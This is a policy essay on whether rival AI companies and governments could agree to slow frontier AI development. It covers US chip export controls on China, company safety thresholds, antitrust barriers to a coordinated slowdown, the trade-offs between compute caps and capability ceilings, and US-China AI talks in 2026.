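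DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal to export to China, so V3 is better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what China could do without American chips. It does support the claim that shortages encourage efficiency, because DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage communication, partly to make up for the slower links between chips that the export rule had caused. American developers can use such methods too once DeepSeek publishes them.

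The growth of China's chip industry is a stronger argument. China's government has turned away better foreign chips to help its own manufacturers, which shows it will accept worse chips to become independent. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so the controls can't have started this effort, though they probably made it more urgent. If the effort succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most of the world's chips from a few factories in countries friendly to the United States. They will need access to Chinese factories, and the United States will have less to offer or withhold in negotiations.

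The claim about cooperation is difficult to test. In November 2026, only days after the rule on remote access, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The controls evidently didn't prevent talks, but promising to cooperate is much easier than letting inspectors into a data centre. China was also threatening countermeasures, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to strain relations.

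Both arguments fit the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a wider spread in capability lowers the risk of disaster and enmity raises it. As an invented example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and controls widen the spread in capability from 0.5 to 0.75. The risk falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If the controls also raise enmity to 1, the risk instead rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. A government therefore can't judge controls by the size of its lead alone.

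### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The rule on remote access is the best test so far. If Chinese developers depended on chips abroad, the models they train in 2027 should fall further behind, especially on private tests, where copying helps least. If the gap stays the same, either they found other chips or a lack of chips wasn't holding them back. Better estimates of smuggling would help show which explanation is right. Researchers could also check whether the gap grows when American companies restrict access to their models, which would suggest China relies more on copying than on compute.

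Economists could test whether export controls sped up China's chip industry by comparing its investment in advanced chips with investment in older kinds that the controls don't cover. If both grew equally fast, industrial policy would be the more likely cause.

China's demands in negotiations would be the clearest evidence of how the controls affect a deal. If Chinese negotiators offered inspections in return for chips, the controls would have given the United States something to trade. If they refused to discuss inspections until the controls ended, or no longer wanted the chips, the critics' argument would be stronger.

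## Could rival companies and governments make such an agreement now?

AI companies set capability thresholds for themselves before governments began to discuss shared ones. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

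OpenAI kept the thresholds in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but released a model that had passed one of them. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level, for cyberattacks, and two days later it began to release the model. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The threshold therefore triggered safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough.

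Anthropic's reversal shows that a company can rewrite its own limit when the limit becomes expensive. A shared threshold might still hold, because an agreement would remove much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited. But a pause would have cost Anthropic revenue even without that pressure, so nobody can tell whether it would have kept its promise.

Companies have also slowed down without an agreement. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It has since postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects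 continue, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress would be about 1.6 points.

Rivals kept releasing models. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the partisan site Freedom Bunker's account of the reaction to Amodei's second essay.

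Outsiders also can't check a delay that a company imposes on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The best evidence is the prospectus for its stock market listing, in which Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the date probably moved. Similarly, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reports, without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

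### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

A joint slowdown would spread the burden among companies, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", so a court won't consider any justification. For most others, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

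A pact to slow AI could count as an agreement to restrict output, because the companies would be limiting the quality of their products and how soon customers could buy them.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this because a company can't defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument about their race.

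Governments have also acted against agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements kept cars dirtier than they needed to be, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to make models safer. A court might give some weight to that difference, but the slowdown would still be an agreement among rivals not to outdo one another.

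A compute cap that companies agreed among themselves would probably be the hardest limit to defend in court, because it closely resembles a production quota. A plain capability ceiling is little better, because it limits quality directly. A shared safety threshold has a better chance if each company may develop as fast as it likes after passing the tests, because it then looks more like an ordinary product standard. Holland & Knight describe this version of Amodei's plan as a series of checkpoints, where a model with a certain dangerous ability must meet certain safety requirements before its developer goes further. But if the companies chose requirements that none of them could meet for a year, a court could still treat the standard as a disguised slowdown.

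Existing antitrust safe harbours cover only some kinds of cooperation between AI companies. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and partners that notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. AI companies could study safety together under the Act. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a pact to slow capabilities would.

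The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, also published a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought exchanging technical details of threats was unlikely to harm competition. AI companies could probably share incident reports and weaknesses in their models on the same basis. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier.

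### Exemptions, guidance and a lawsuit

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In September, Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

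Antitrust officials are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law allows enough cooperation on safety but has offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

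In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on safety cooperation, but it doesn't appear to have published any by early December. The AI guidance it announced on 3 December instead concerns how prosecutors judge a company's internal controls, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One worried that if officials could weigh safety against competition, other social goals could then justify other cartels. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes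 leave more room for coordination than the debate suggests.

A favourable letter wouldn't stop customers from suing. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down had made their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence they cited the executives' public support for Amodei's first essay and the open letter that employees had signed in July. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object when a company slows down alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (ETV Bharat, 2026) adds that they don't object when companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

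The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and it is far from clear that praising an essay counts as one. But even a weak case could make companies' lawyers nervous about further talks.

Most of these problems disappear if a government imposes the limit. If Congress required every frontier developer to meet a threshold or stay under a compute cap, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need a pact. The same would be true if governments negotiated a treaty and enforced it at home. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a quick private deal, but a much smaller one to an agreement between states.

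### Who gains from each limit

Each design would favor some competitors over others. The entries below are inferences from how the limits work and assume developers would still be allowed to use their remaining chips to serve customers.

| Party | Same compute cap for everyone | Same percentage cut for everyone | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the most chips | Loses its main advantage | Keeps its advantage | Can use spare chips to win customers |
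| Company with better algorithms but fewer chips | Gains, because rivals can't outspend it | Still has fewer chips | Reaches the ceiling cheaply but can't pass it |
| Leader already at the ceiling | May keep improving | May keep improving, more slowly | Must wait while others catch up |
| Follower | Can add chips up to the cap | Has to cut back while behind | Can catch up |
| State with a chip industry | Gains leverage but may lose sales | The same | May keep most of its chip sales |
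| State without one | Loses little unless it planned to train large models | May fall further behind | Loses little if its developers are far below the ceiling |

A follower could readily accept a capability ceiling, since the leader would lose the most at first. The leader would prefer a threshold that it could pass by improving its safeguards, or a waiting period that applied to everyone, such as the one Amodei proposes.

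Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a reason to examine the terms of his proposal carefully, but a proposal that benefits the leading company can still reduce the danger to everyone else.

Tests and audits would burden small developers more than a compute cap would. A start-up with 1,000 chips may never come near the cap, but a safety audit could cost it almost as much as it would cost a far larger company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the leading companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI, which largely answers the objection for ordinary start-ups. The exemption wouldn't help a company that is about to become a frontier developer but hasn't yet built a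 large compliance department.

The bargaining is harder between states. An equal compute cap would remove the US advantage in chips, so the US would probably prefer that both countries cut their compute by the same percentage. China has the opposite interest, and it might come to resent a permanently smaller allowance of chips, as Japan resented its smaller allowance of battleships.

A capability ceiling would let China catch up with the United States. The United States might accept this if the ceiling was low enough that equality wasn't frightening, and if inspectors could watch for a sudden attempt to exceed it. It could also offer China chips for ordinary commercial use in return for those inspections. A waiting period would change the countries' relative positions less, but China would have little reason to adopt one if it expected to remain behind.

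Chip-making countries would have to agree too. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could lose sales under a freeze on chips, and inspectors would need access to some of their factories. Countries with neither chip factories nor frontier developers would mostly care whether they could still use AI. They could accept a limit on large training runs more easily than a limit on all advanced chips, because a chip limit might stop them from building data centres for their own hospitals and businesses.

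Amodei's terms would be especially difficult for China, because he wants democracies to slow down while keeping their export controls and restricting Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. China would then stay behind even if it showed the same restraint.

### What is already in place

Access for outside evaluators is the most concrete result so far. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. However, thezvi finds that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, because real employee-like access exposes intellectual property. The evaluators can help show whether a company keeps its word, but neither company has promised them a limit on capability or total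 compute.

The White House Accord of 29 September is broader and weaker. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Under its terms, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check safety, accept an external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or penalties. The blogger thinks every signatory already had most of these arrangements. The accord mentions turning the measures into law later, which could make it more important, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

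Binding limits would need approval from Congress and probably from Trump. The Democrats' new majority makes an AI law more likely, but Trump opposes controls on AI and could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, so that states such as California could impose stricter rules without waiting for Washington. A state law could restrain developers that want to do business in that state, but it couldn't bind China.

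The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The incident channel could help each government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither has promised the other that it will hold back its developers.

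A small precedent for a shared limit came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement restricts one use of AI and doesn't provide for inspections. It was probably easy to accept because neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) offers some common ground. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to assess systems according to their risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It sets no limit on compute or capabilities. Risk-based testing would fit these principles fairly well, but a compute limit resembling American export controls would not. The initiative is only a statement of principles, however, and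 Chinese officials could take a different position in negotiations.

### Who should set the pace, and who wants to

Many critics object to companies deciding this among themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. OpenAI's leaders partly agree with the critics. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they think the laboratories alone shouldn't decide how far AI may surpass people. Amodei also says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

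The practical disagreement is therefore about what companies should do until governments act. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, because each could refuse to release a dangerous one. The European Union's antitrust chief thinks competition can reduce the risks from AI (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

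This works well for faults that customers notice, because they can switch suppliers or sue. It works less well for a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people and cost more than any company could pay. In that case more competition may only speed up the race, as it does in Gan's model.

A government agency with the power to shut down AI could favour particular companies or follow political instructions. Le Pogam complains that Amodei gives much thought to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce these risks, but regulators would still need some discretion.

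Others argue that an American slowdown would mainly help China, and a long one-sided pause could give away the American lead. AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would also have less to copy during a slowdown, so a shorter or partial one would give up less of the lead. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Neither argument justifies pausing indefinitely while waiting for China, but both weaken the claim that the United States can do nothing until China signs.

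Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposed slowdown is much too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. A permanent ban like the one that Casar and Sanders propose would address that concern more directly, but it would be even harder to enact under a president who opposes slower development.

Choussat and Khoja think the remaining obstacle is political, since governments could start inspecting AI companies with existing methods. The September accord with Trump supports their view. Its signatories included executives who had called for a slowdown or binding federal rules, but the accord contained neither.

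Better design could still make governments and companies more willing to enter an agreement. A government is more likely to accept inspections that protect its companies' secrets, and a company is more likely to accept a threshold if its lawyers know it is legal. But better design would do little to persuade a government that would rather win the race than end it. The United States is still trying to stay ahead, and China has made no public offer to hold back its developers.
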